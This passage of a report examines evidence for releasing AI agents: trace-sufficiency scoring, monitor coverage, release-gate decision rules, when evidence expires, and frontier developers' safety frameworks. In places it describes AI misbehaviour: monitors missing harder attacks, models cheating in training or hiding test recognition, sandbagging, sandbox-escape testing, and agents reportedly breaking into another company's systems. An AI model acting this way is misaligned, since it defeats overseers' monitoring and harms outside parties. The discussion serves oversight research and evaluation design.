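No numerical cut-off separates the raw record, which scored 0.542, from the instrumented record, which scored 0.667. Solozobov ran the gate with the option that requires F07 to be fully present, and only the instrumented record meets that requirement. A record with ten fields present, F10 partial and F07 missing would score 0.875 and still fail for the same reason. Even without that option, the gate blocks the raw record if the user scores it without naming a release decision, because its verdict then falls to insufficient.

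The instrumented record passes only because the gate was on a lenient setting. Its two remaining gaps concern replay, so its verdict is conditional, and under the published rules the strict setting would block it too. A company using the lenient setting would also be relying on a distinction between insufficient and conditional verdicts that Solozobov's paper doesn't define exactly.

### Four other traces

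The tool also scored four traces from other sources. Two are public records of agents, one from a coding session and one from a web-research task that a judge had marked against a rubric. The third is a log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, made with a stand-in for a language model. The fourth is an imitation Inspect log that Solozobov wrote by hand to be as complete as possible.

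| Trace | Present | Partial | Missing | Score | Verdict | Blocking gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 | Insufficient | F02, F03, F07, F09, F10 |
| Web research | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 | Insufficient | F02, F03, F06, F09, F10 |
| Inspect log | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | Conditional | F03, F09, F10 |
| Handwritten log | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 | Conditional | F10 |

None of these records reached the top verdict. The coding session and the web-research trace have identical scores but need different repairs. The coding session has no identified scorer, while the web-research trace names its scorer but has an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. The Inspect log and the instrumented billing record also have the same score, although only the billing record specifies the model version. A reviewer needs the list of blocking gaps to see the difference within each pair.

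The scores also overstate how much the traces contain. Whoever runs the tool supplies F01, the purpose of the evaluation, and the card supplies F12, the statement of what the record can't support. Of the three fields present for the coding session, only the raw messages came from the trace. Without F01 and F12, each public trace would score 3.5 out of 10, or 0.35. Nobody had prepared the traces as evidence for a release, so the low scores aren't a criticism of the people who shared them.

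### Monitor coverage

F07 can be complete without any evidence that a monitor did its work. None of the four traces above mentioned a monitor, and where F07 was present, it was because the trace identified a scorer. A trace can also name a monitor that examined only a few of the agent's actions.

Solozobov therefore adds a second check. The user can list which tools count as risky, and by default all tools do. For each turn in which the agent uses a risky tool, the trace must contain a numerical suspicion score from an identified monitor, stored with the tool calls it covers. A single such turn without a score blocks the release.

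Two synthetic traces from a payments agent illustrate the rule. In the first, the monitor scored all three risky turns, so coverage is 100% and the trace passes. In the second, it scored only one of three risky turns, missing a money transfer and a record deletion, so coverage is 33% and the gate blocks the trace. If the company counts only the transfer and the deletion as risky, the second trace's coverage drops to zero.

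The company could also define the list in its own favour. If it counted only the one monitored turn as risky, the second trace would have full coverage, so an outside reviewer has to examine the list as carefully as the result.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the monitor was right. In the login repair, the monitor scored all three of the agent's suspicious steps, which is full coverage, but it gave 0.1 to the script containing the forbidden change. Solozobov cites a separate benchmark in which one monitor's catch rate fell from 94.9% on one set of attacks to 60.3% on a harder set. The monitor could have scored every turn in both sets.

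### How much weight the Card can bear

The Card's main strength is reproducibility. It counts fields by fixed rules, without a language model as judge, so the same trace always produces the same card. Anyone can check a verdict or dispute a particular field. A reviewer can say "F07 is missing" instead of complaining vaguely about thin evidence, which is useful even if the score has no deeper meaning.

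It is much less certain whether the fields are the right ones. One independent researcher chose the required evidence, and Solozobov calls this choice the most consequential threat to the method's validity. No second person has labelled the same records to see whether they would require the same items. The tool also departs from the design in ways that matter at a release gate. It covers responsibility and evaluation awareness only indirectly, and it scores whole traces, so the score can't show which of fifty tool calls lacks a permission decision.

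The billing pair doesn't show that reviewers would make better decisions with the instrumented record. Solozobov wrote both versions, and the instrumented one contains items that the tool looks for, so its higher score shows only that the tool counts as intended. There is also little evidence from real harnesses. The tool can read logs from Inspect and from ControlArena, a set of test environments for monitoring agents, but Solozobov's only ControlArena test used a synthetic example.

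A test can also score highly on the Card when its result is poor. The coding agent's test was well documented, so it could score highly even though the safeguards stopped only 240 of 300 writes. Solozobov states that the Card measures what a harness kept and that "it sets no threshold above which an evaluation is sound".

A company that wrote "a score of at least 0.6" into its release policy would therefore be adding a threshold that isn't in the paper. To justify one, it would need evidence that reviewers reach correct conclusions from records that meet the threshold and often fail to when records fall below it.

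### A benchmark for sufficiency scores

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often different checks mistake an inadequate record for an adequate one. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight kinds of record, such as signed chains of delegation and logs from a firewall that screens tool calls. Each kind appears once complete and seven times damaged, for example with the policy removed or with conflicting evidence of who acted. Fixed rules determine the correct answers, with 8 cases sufficient and 56 insufficient.

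| Check | Cases called sufficient | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A linked trace exists | 56 | 48 (75% of all cases) |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A signed or chained log entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the validator for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Property-by-property scorer | 8 | 0 |

The first three checks test only whether a record exists, and all three missed every case with a missing policy, missing delegation or conflicting identities. This supports the Card's basic idea that a log may not contain the evidence a particular decision needs. However, the percentages mean little outside the benchmark because seven in eight of its cases are insufficient by design, so a rule that called every case sufficient would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

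The property-by-property scorer, which works most like the Card, did no better on whole cases than a list of documents or an ordinary validator. It should have the advantage of locating the gap in a record, but it classified only 288 of 512 individual properties correctly (56.25%). It correctly judged whether the record showed who acted in 48 of 64 cases, the same number as a rule that always answered "sufficient" would have got right. A company that relied on such a scorer to choose its next repair would often fix the wrong part of its logging.

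None of this is an independent test of the Card. The same author built the Card and the benchmark, and no human reviewer has checked the benchmark's answers. Two passes of the labelling rules produced identical labels, which shows only that the rules run consistently.

### Where the levels in AgentStripes come from

Naik and colleagues ask a broader question than Solozobov, namely how well a released version of an agent is engineered and how strongly the evidence shows it. Their experience is still useful because they measured which parts of their scoring system affected the outcome. Language-model judges rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run can continue without limit. Each rating $r_i$ also earns an evidence credit $e_i$. The credit is 0.5 for documentation, 0.7 for most code, 0.85 for the developer's own test runs, and up to 1 for tests by others. A capability then contributes

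$$c_i = \frac{r_i}{3}\, e_i$$

to a weighted average $S$ on a scale from 0 to 100. Every 12.5 points earn one "stripe", up to seven.

This formula merges two questions that a release gate has to keep apart. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard that the judges found in the code, which earns 0.47. Naik and colleagues limit the problem with minimum requirements that a high average can't offset:

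$$\text{final level} = \min(\text{stripes earned by the score},\ \text{limit set by the requirements})$$

An agent can't have more than one stripe if it is rated below 2 on any of the main safety capabilities. No agent can have more than two stripes until test runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.

The researchers applied the scheme to 30 public code repositories without running the agents, so none could earn more than two stripes. They then changed the credits, weights and other scoring settings at random 2,000 times. The stripes earned by the score changed for a median of 9 repositories, but the final level never changed for more than one. When they also varied the minimum requirements, a median of 10 final levels changed. Lowering just the safety requirement from 2 to 1 changed 13. In this sample, the levels depended far more on the minimum requirements, which the researchers had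 set by their own judgement, than on whether code evidence received a credit of 0.7 or 0.8.

The levels also depended on which files the judges saw. When a new panel received the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When a new panel received a different selection of files for most repositories, only 11 of 22 levels agreed, which is no better than chance. The two panels' ratings still agreed well for capabilities that both had rated. The levels differed because of capabilities that one panel rated and the other could not, since the relevant file was no longer in the selection.

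AgentStripes reports such a level as undetermined and gives a range, as it did for 12 of the 30 repositories. Whenever the judges couldn't assess a required capability, the repository contained the material they needed, but nobody had shown it to them. Solozobov's tool avoids disagreements between judges but can have the same problem. If somebody exports a trace without its permission log, the tool records the permissions as missing, just as it would if the harness had never saved them. The company should confirm that it has exported everything before it concludes that its harness needs repair.

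### What calibration would require

Neither scheme has been calibrated. Solozobov proposes that two people label the required evidence independently, to show whether the lists depend on one person's judgment. Naik and colleagues propose that independent assessors grade a fresh sample of agents, and that other testers measure how those agents cope with injected faults and authorised attacks. One of their hypotheses is that agents held back by the safety requirement have a violation rate at least 10 percentage points higher than agents with the same score that pass it.

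Researchers could test a sufficiency score by checking whether reviewers can work out from the record what happened. They could take complete records of runs, remove one field at a time, ask reviewers whether the safeguards stopped the agent, and compare the answers with the complete records. A study of failures could calibrate AgentStripes, but it would be the wrong test for a sufficiency score because a dangerous agent can leave a perfect record.

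Yun and colleagues did something similar for one item, withholding the table that linked an agent's citations to its documents. Repeating the experiment for each of the twelve fields would show which gaps lead reviewers to wrong or unsupported answers, and for which claims. The company could then require the fields behind those gaps by name, without deciding whether 0.7 is a good score.

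## How a gate combines evidence, and when old evidence stops counting

Before the company with the coding agent decides on write access, it will have a safeguard result, a verdict on whether its records are sufficient, marks from a grader and the same figures for the previous version of the agent. Its decision rule has to cover every combination of these. Most published rules come from ordinary business software, such as support chatbots, whose developers release new versions often enough to need an automatic gate.

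### A decision rule in order

The company's rule might have five steps. The gate stops at the first step that fails.

1. Completeness: every run on the planned list has a record, and every record meets the evidence-sufficiency threshold. If not, the gate holds the release while the company repairs its logging and reruns the tests.
2. Scorer reliability: the grader, in the exact version that marked these runs, agrees closely enough with human labels on similar cases. If not, people mark the runs.
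3. Fixed conditions: the upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is below 2%, and the agent deleted no customer data in any run. If either condition fails, the gate blocks the release.
4. Regression: the new version is not much worse than the current one. A probable regression blocks the release, and an unclear comparison goes to a human reviewer.
5. If nothing has stopped the release, it passes.

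*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, has a rule that puts an incomplete record on hold whatever the score, so two versions with identical scores can get different decisions.

Applying the steps in strict order can discard evidence of a serious failure. Suppose half the records are missing, but a surviving trace shows the agent deleting a customer's database. Under step 1 the company would repair its logging and rerun the tests, and the deletion might not happen again. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this problem. It is used at an IT consultancy that assesses clients' document assistants, which look up passages in company files and answer questions from them. The gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. One blocking case blocks the whole release,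 even if other cases can't be evaluated. The coding agent's rule needs the same exception, because only a pass requires a complete record.

### Conditions that no other result can offset

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines quality, cost and speed into a weighted score, but any version that violates policy fails regardless of its score. To test this, Maiorano removed key safety constraints from the prompt of a system that routes support tickets. The policy pass rate fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the altered system in both cases. Faults this large are easy to catch, so the test is only weak evidence that the gate would catch subtle ones.

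The weighted score handles missing evidence less safely. If a metric is missing, the harness reports the gap but averages the remaining metrics. Suppose a version scores 0.3 for faithfulness to its sources, which has a weight of 0.2, and 0.9 on every other metric. Its overall score is 0.78, but this rises to 0.90 if the faithfulness test crashes.

A second paper, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), tests a gate that does not average its measures. It followed a marketing assistant through 38 evaluation runs and more than 20 internal releases. A version had to pass on all five measures: task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety, and whether answers that needed sources cited them. The gate marked two versions for rollback, its most severe verdict, and would have promoted both without the citation measure.

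The rollback line is 70% of each target. The safety target is a 95% pass rate, which puts its rollback line at 66.5%, so a version that fails 30% of its safety tests is only held for engineers to examine. That might be acceptable for a marketing assistant still under development, but the coding agent's gate should block any version that misses the safety target.

### Fail-closed behaviour and overrides

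The wording of a condition can determine whether a gate fails closed. *NOMOS* (2026), which concerns rules for individual tool calls, distinguishes preconditions from prohibitions. A precondition blocks an action until a necessary fact is present, while a prohibition blocks it only while a forbidding fact is present, so the action goes through if that fact is missing. The company should therefore write "release only if the records show that no run deleted customer data" rather than "do not release if a run deleted customer data", because only the first wording blocks release when the log is empty.

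Some gates fail open. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), if the program that checks an agent's tool calls crashes, the call goes ahead, because the designers did not want faults in the checker to block legitimate work. This can make sense for a single call that is easy to reverse. Failing open is harder to justify at a release gate, because it puts an untested system in front of customers to avoid what is usually only a delay.

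*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) recommends marking a judge model's timeout or malformed answer as "unassessed" and sending it to a person. If the judge disagrees with a rejection by a fixed rule, someone should investigate, but the judge may not overturn the rejection.

A person with enough authority may still make an exception. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, requires each exception to be recorded with a reason, an approver and an expiry date. The exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. Where severe or irreversible harm is possible, the approver can't be the evaluation owner or the business owner. Suppose the coding agent's safeguards fail three times in 300, always on a type of server that one customer doesn't have. The head of security could approve a 30-day release to that customer. The claim about the safeguards would remain unproven,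 and the company could not cite the exception as a pass for the next version.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes that release also require signed expert reviews of questions that no metric settles, such as ethical acceptability. The signatures show who approved what.

Overrides can also happen without approval. An engineer might switch a check from "block" to "observe", so AGO has a fixed list of critical checks, including one for leaked personal data, that block under any setting. Gupta warns against automatically replacing a test's expected result with whatever the latest version does, since a regression would then look like an approved change.

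### How reliable AGO's judges were

AGO's second safeguard is a check on the judge model. Before the model's marks can be used to block a client's release, consultants compare them with labels from two people on at least 100 cases from that client's field. Until then, the marks can only be used to send cases to review.

Zeloni and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o as judges on RAGBench, a public collection of answers with their source documents. Each model scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets, on whether the documents supported them. The study measured reliability by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a supported answer above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheaper model, reached 0.603 and GPT-4o reached 0.783. GPT-4.1 nano returned no malformed output and gave plausible explanations, so its low reliability was not apparent from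 its answers.

GPT-4o's reliability ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on expert questions. With 100 answers per dataset, some of that spread is chance, but it is wide enough to cast doubt on a general certificate of reliability. Both judges are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. RAGBench's reference labels also came from language models, calibrated against human annotations, so the study measures agreement with those labels and not directly with people.

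Rule-based checkers need testing too. Gupta's checker must classify at least 95% of 55 invented cases correctly and miss none of the 12 marked critical. It classified all 55 correctly, though Gupta wrote both the cases and the rules.

### Three simulated scenarios

To detect a regression, AGO uses the test results to estimate the probability $\rho$ that the new version's pass rate, $p_B$, is more than three percentage points below the old version's, $p_A$:

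$$\rho = P(p_B < p_A - 0.03 \mid \text{data})$$

The gate blocks the release if $\rho$ is at least 0.8. A "balanced" policy sends the release to a reviewer if $\rho$ is at least 0.5, and a stricter "decision-grade" policy does so if it is at least 0.4. Zeloni and colleagues compared both policies with a naive gate that promotes a new version unless its observed pass rate is more than three points below the old version's.

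They simulated new versions that were five points worse than the old one, unchanged, or five points better. For each scenario and test size, they ran 1,000 simulated tests, with sizes ranging from 20 to 200 cases. The table shows the share of versions promoted, with the range across test sizes.

| True change | Naive | Balanced | Decision-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 29.3–41.8% | 29.8–43.9% | 22.2–35.1% |
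| Unchanged | 56.3–82.1% | 60.6–83.0% | 51.4–76.2% |
| Five points better | 76.7–99.8% | 77.4–99.8% | 71.5–99.4% |

The decision-grade policy promoted fewer worsened versions than the naive gate at every test size. With 200 cases, it reduced these unsafe promotions from 29.3% to 22.2%, but it also stopped more unchanged versions (23.8% instead of 17.9%). It promoted slightly fewer improved versions at that size (99.4% instead of 99.8%), and the difference was larger with 20 cases (71.5% instead of 76.7%).

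The balanced policy did not consistently protect better than the naive gate, because $\rho$ reaches 0.5 at roughly the point where the observed drop reaches three points, so the two rules are nearly the same. The decision-grade policy helps because its review threshold is lower. Larger tests helped more. Under that policy, going from 20 cases to 200 cut unsafe promotions from 33.0% to 22.2% and raised the share of improved versions promoted from 71.5% to 99.4%.

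A simulation can measure these errors because its designers know which versions are worse, something nobody knows in a real release. It can't show how often real versions get worse, or by how much. This one also assumed that every case was marked correctly, although the same paper found judges to be unreliable. It didn't include the human reviewers either. With 200 cases, the decision-grade policy sent 41.6% of the worsened versions to review, so in practice much of the protection would depend on the reviewers' decisions.

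These are ordinary enterprise systems, where a bad release means more wrong answers about company documents. Promoting 22% of worsened versions may be tolerable there, but that rate would be far too high for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Comparing each version with the previous one also can't replace a fixed limit. Ten releases in a row could each be two points worse than the last, which is within AGO's margin, and the tenth would be 20 points worse than the original.

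### Which changes make evidence expire

A gate approval applies to the system as it was when checked. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies approvals in software that reconfigures itself while running. In five simulated environments, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the check eight steps later. Age alone therefore doesn't determine when an approval stops being valid, so a gate needs both an expiry date and a check for changes.

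An old result still describes the system the testers examined. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends asking which part of a conclusion depends on the current system. For the coding agent, the answer depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's abilities and behaviour, and the monitor's catch rate | Tests showing that a server refuses forbidden commands from any source |
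| Prompt | How often the agent attempts forbidden changes | Tests of the permission system |
| Tools | The list of ways past the permission settings, and trials based on it | The grader's reliability on unchanged tasks |
| Permissions | Safeguard tests and estimates of possible damage | The identity of the model |
| Data the agent reads | Resistance to hidden instructions, and success on customers' systems | Tests that don't use the data |
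| Scorer | All marks, and the study of the scorer's reliability | Complete traces, which a new scorer can mark again |

The company may not know that the model has changed, particularly if another developer supplies it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined model providers' terms and documents and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or a notice period. Providers announce changes on a website, if at all, and not in the model's replies. One model's behavior changed within a year while its name stayed the same. A company that can't fingerprint the model should at least repeat a fixed set of tests regularly.

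### When a gate may accept an old result

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when a gate may accept an old result for a new candidate. The record must meet six conditions:

- It carries a valid signature from someone whom the policy authorises to run that check.
- The rules for the check have not changed, including its list of inputs and its maximum age.
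- The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
- Digital fingerprints match for every input on the list.
- The record has not expired.
- The result was a pass.

The candidate must also have been prepared under the current policy, and each mandatory check needs a valid record. One program plans which checks to rerun, but the gate doesn't use that plan. It examines the records directly, so a planning error can't cause a release without the required records.

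Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested release gates against nine manipulations and faults, such as editing a failed privacy result or letting the model's own team sign its robustness test. Their gate held back eight of the nine releases. A gate that only verified signatures held back three, and one that relied on the planner held back one. In the case their gate missed, someone had changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compared. The definition wasn't listed among the test's inputs, so every fingerprint still matched.

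### The replay of 714 pipelines

To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool for machine-learning pipelines. Developers list the inputs to each stage, such as training or evaluation, and the tool reruns a stage only if a listed input changes. The researchers replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 pipelines and compared each stage's list with the code and settings that the stage refers to.

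Reuse avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of the changes, the tool would have reused at least one result after an undeclared input had changed. This affected 218 pipelines (31%). Evaluation stages, which produce the evidence for a gate, had the highest rate of stale results, at 4.9% of those reused, compared with 2.0% for data preparation.

Many stale results would have come out the same if rerun. In a manual audit of 40 cases, 36 had a real undeclared input, but the change plausibly altered the output in only 14. Extrapolating to the whole set suggests that about 1.2% of changes plausibly altered an output.

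One of the serious cases came from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the evaluation script that had treated 1 as the maximum estimated value instead of the minimum. The script was not on the list of inputs, so the tool would have kept the old figures on how fair the valuations were. The developers added their scripts to the lists that August, and the replay found no stale results in the next 141 changes.

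Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared several remedies, including two that change when a stage reruns.

| Rule for reuse | Stage runs avoided | Changes with a stale result |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the declared inputs | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Also track the code that each stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change to a file that no stage declares | 45.3% | 0.4% |

Tracking imported code automatically is clearly the better choice. Rerunning everything is fail-closed, but it loses nearly half of the savings without lowering the rate of stale results below what automatic tracking achieves. Rerunning a random 10% of reused stages, and declaring each missing input this exposed, removed at most 22% of the changes with stale results.

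The stale rates are probably too low, because the analysis couldn't detect every file that a stage opens. They also leave out updates to installed software, and including these would raise the 3.3% rate to 13.2%. The rates may not hold for a company's own pipeline, because many public projects are coursework or hobbies and a saved change is not a release. There is also little direct confirmation. The researchers tried to rerun 40 flagged cases, but only three gave a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one of those.

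### A permission added after testing

Srivastava's R-BED replaces all-or-nothing fingerprint matching with a graded rule. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how much it depends on each. The effect of a change on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the changed component.

| Dependence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
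| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but can't support new powers for the system. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Srivastava states that no part of the method has been validated empirically, and its worked example, a refund agent, is invented. The table also ignores the combined effect of many patches. Zhao's framework similarly rechecks only the claims downstream of a change. Both methods rely on complete lists of dependencies, but 66% of the pipelines in the replay had at least one stage with undeclared code.

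Suppose the coding agent passes its gate with write access to code repositories, and the company then wants to let it edit payment records. The model, prompt and monitor stay the same. If the company treats the new permission as a major change, R-BED's table might give these results:

| Existing result | Dependence on permissions | Status for the new release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got past the permission settings in 2 of 100 trials | Critical | Invalid, since payment access may open a new way past them |
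| The safeguards stopped 299 of 300 provoked writes | Critical | Invalid, since the permission rules have changed and no trial involved payments |
| Engineers can undo unauthorised changes in time | Critical | Invalid, since money may leave an account before anyone notices |
| The monitor recognises suspicious code changes | Relevant | Retest, with payment commands added |
| The agent can repair a faulty login page | Peripheral | Survives if a reviewer agrees |
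| The grader correctly detects changed files | None | Survives for files, but the grader needs a new test for payments |
| The model's fingerprint and the original traces | None | Survive |

The original authorisation still covers the agent without payment access, so the company can leave the new permission off and keep the product running while it repeats the tests.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate would reject every record that lists permissions as an input, including the one for the login repair. This requires an extra test but prevents arguments about the size of the change. Under R-BED, a team in a hurry could call the new permission a patch, and a reviewer could then approve the three critical results without any new trials. The company should therefore have someone outside the team decide how large the change is.

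## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require before release

The company with the coding agent can state its main limits as figures, such as 10 successes in 100 trials, but the leading frontier developers' policies contain few such figures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define levels of dangerous ability, mostly in words, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Anthropic has replaced most of its fixed conditions with a duty to argue that its models are safe enough. All three judge their own evidence and make the final decision themselves.

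### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The current version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rewrite was under way in August 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by December.

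The levels apply to three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the risk from each must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, but only as "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. Being good at sandbagging would not put a model at High, even though it would cast doubt on the model's low scores in the other categories.

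The levels describe abilities in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical cyber level, which OpenAI first applied to a model in September 2026. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new security flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model meets this description, because they would have to decide how many systems count as "many".

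OpenAI's staff present the evidence in a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which explains how OpenAI designed the protections and checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reads both and judges the remaining risk. It can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject its advice, under the oversight of a board committee. Under Srivastava's R-BED, a business owner could not approve an exception where severe harm is possible, but at OpenAI the executives who run the business make the final decision on every release.

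The process also needs people to do the assessments. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. A model that failed OpenAI's gate could therefore pass later with the same evidence if a competitor had released a high-risk system in the meantime.

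### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on frontier models. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, which are most developed for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

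| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equal to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |
| 3 | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a full production cycle without human intervention |

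For tier 2, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline keeps a series of small improvements from adding up to a dangerous ability unnoticed.

The tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's framework are exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and thinks that monitoring after release may be the best protection. This monitoring can catch misuse early, but because it starts after release, it can't inform the decision to release a model.

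Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the results with "pre-determined" scores that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Low scores can help rule this out, but high scores don't prove it, so OpenAI also considers evidence that takes more work to collect, such as expert red-teaming and tests by outside organisations. The final determination is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

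OpenAI's framework doesn't give the pre-determined test scores that would raise an alarm. Outsiders can't tell whether a score of 40% or 80% on a given test would do so, or whether OpenAI changed the level after seeing the result.

OpenAI's practice under uncertainty is more cautious. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If only 40 of the coding agent's 100 trials were genuine attempts, the company could not rule out a success rate above 10%, so under OpenAI's practice it would add the stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" and does not describe it as a duty. The framework has no equivalent rule for insufficiently tested safeguards.

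OpenAI must add protections before deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the scope and defeaters in a safety case. OpenAI records its assessments in a model report and publishes details in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident.

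OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can decide against an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. Throughout this process, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their opinion, but it does not commit to doing so.

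### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A gate at release comes too late if a model can do damage during training or testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the following month, OpenAI announced work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at all stages of training.

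OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for a new gate that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unprecedented complexity.

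The Indian Express describes the main recommendations:

- Training: developers should clean up the tasks so that a model earns no reward for cheating. They should also track how often it recognises a test, and set thresholds at which this blocks the run.
- Containment: developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, along with every service the model could reach.
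- Monitoring: a live monitor should catch as many harmful actions as possible, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep transcripts in storage that allows nobody to change them.

OpenAI's proposed threshold for test recognition differs from the other thresholds in its policies because it concerns whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI has not published a number for it. A 10% limit would have accepted the marketplace study, in which slightly under 10% of conversations contained signs of test recognition.

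A threshold of this kind could also create a bad incentive, because the measure counts only the suspicions that a model expresses. A developer could meet the threshold with a model that suspects tests as often as before but no longer says so. Another of OpenAI's recommendations, to prevent automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning during training, helps with this. If a grader could mark down a run for what the model wrote in its reasoning, training would teach the model to leave such things out.

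Making transcripts unchangeable prevents later edits, but the transcripts still lack anything the harness didn't save. The recommendations also cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still working on a framework that would turn them into rules.

### Reviews at three stages

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes safety reviews from training to release. A model needs a review to advance from each stage to the next.

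| Stage | Use of the model | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by people and organisations more broadly | Alignment and system-level controls |

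At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. In a sealed research environment, OpenAI can rely mostly on the argument that safeguards prevent harm, and it can test those safeguards by having its strongest models try to escape. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to much of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then has to rely more on the claim that the model will not misuse this access.

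The reviews partly answer the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI researchers leave safety cases until release. They are still open to the group's other objection, that separate cases for separate stages can miss how one stage affects the next. For example, a model that learns to cheat in training carries the habit into its work inside the company. OpenAI tries to detect this by evaluating "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can recognise mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI runs these evaluations during training and again before deployment, so it can see whether the model is becoming harder to monitor.

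Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how often the reviews reach the company's leadership.

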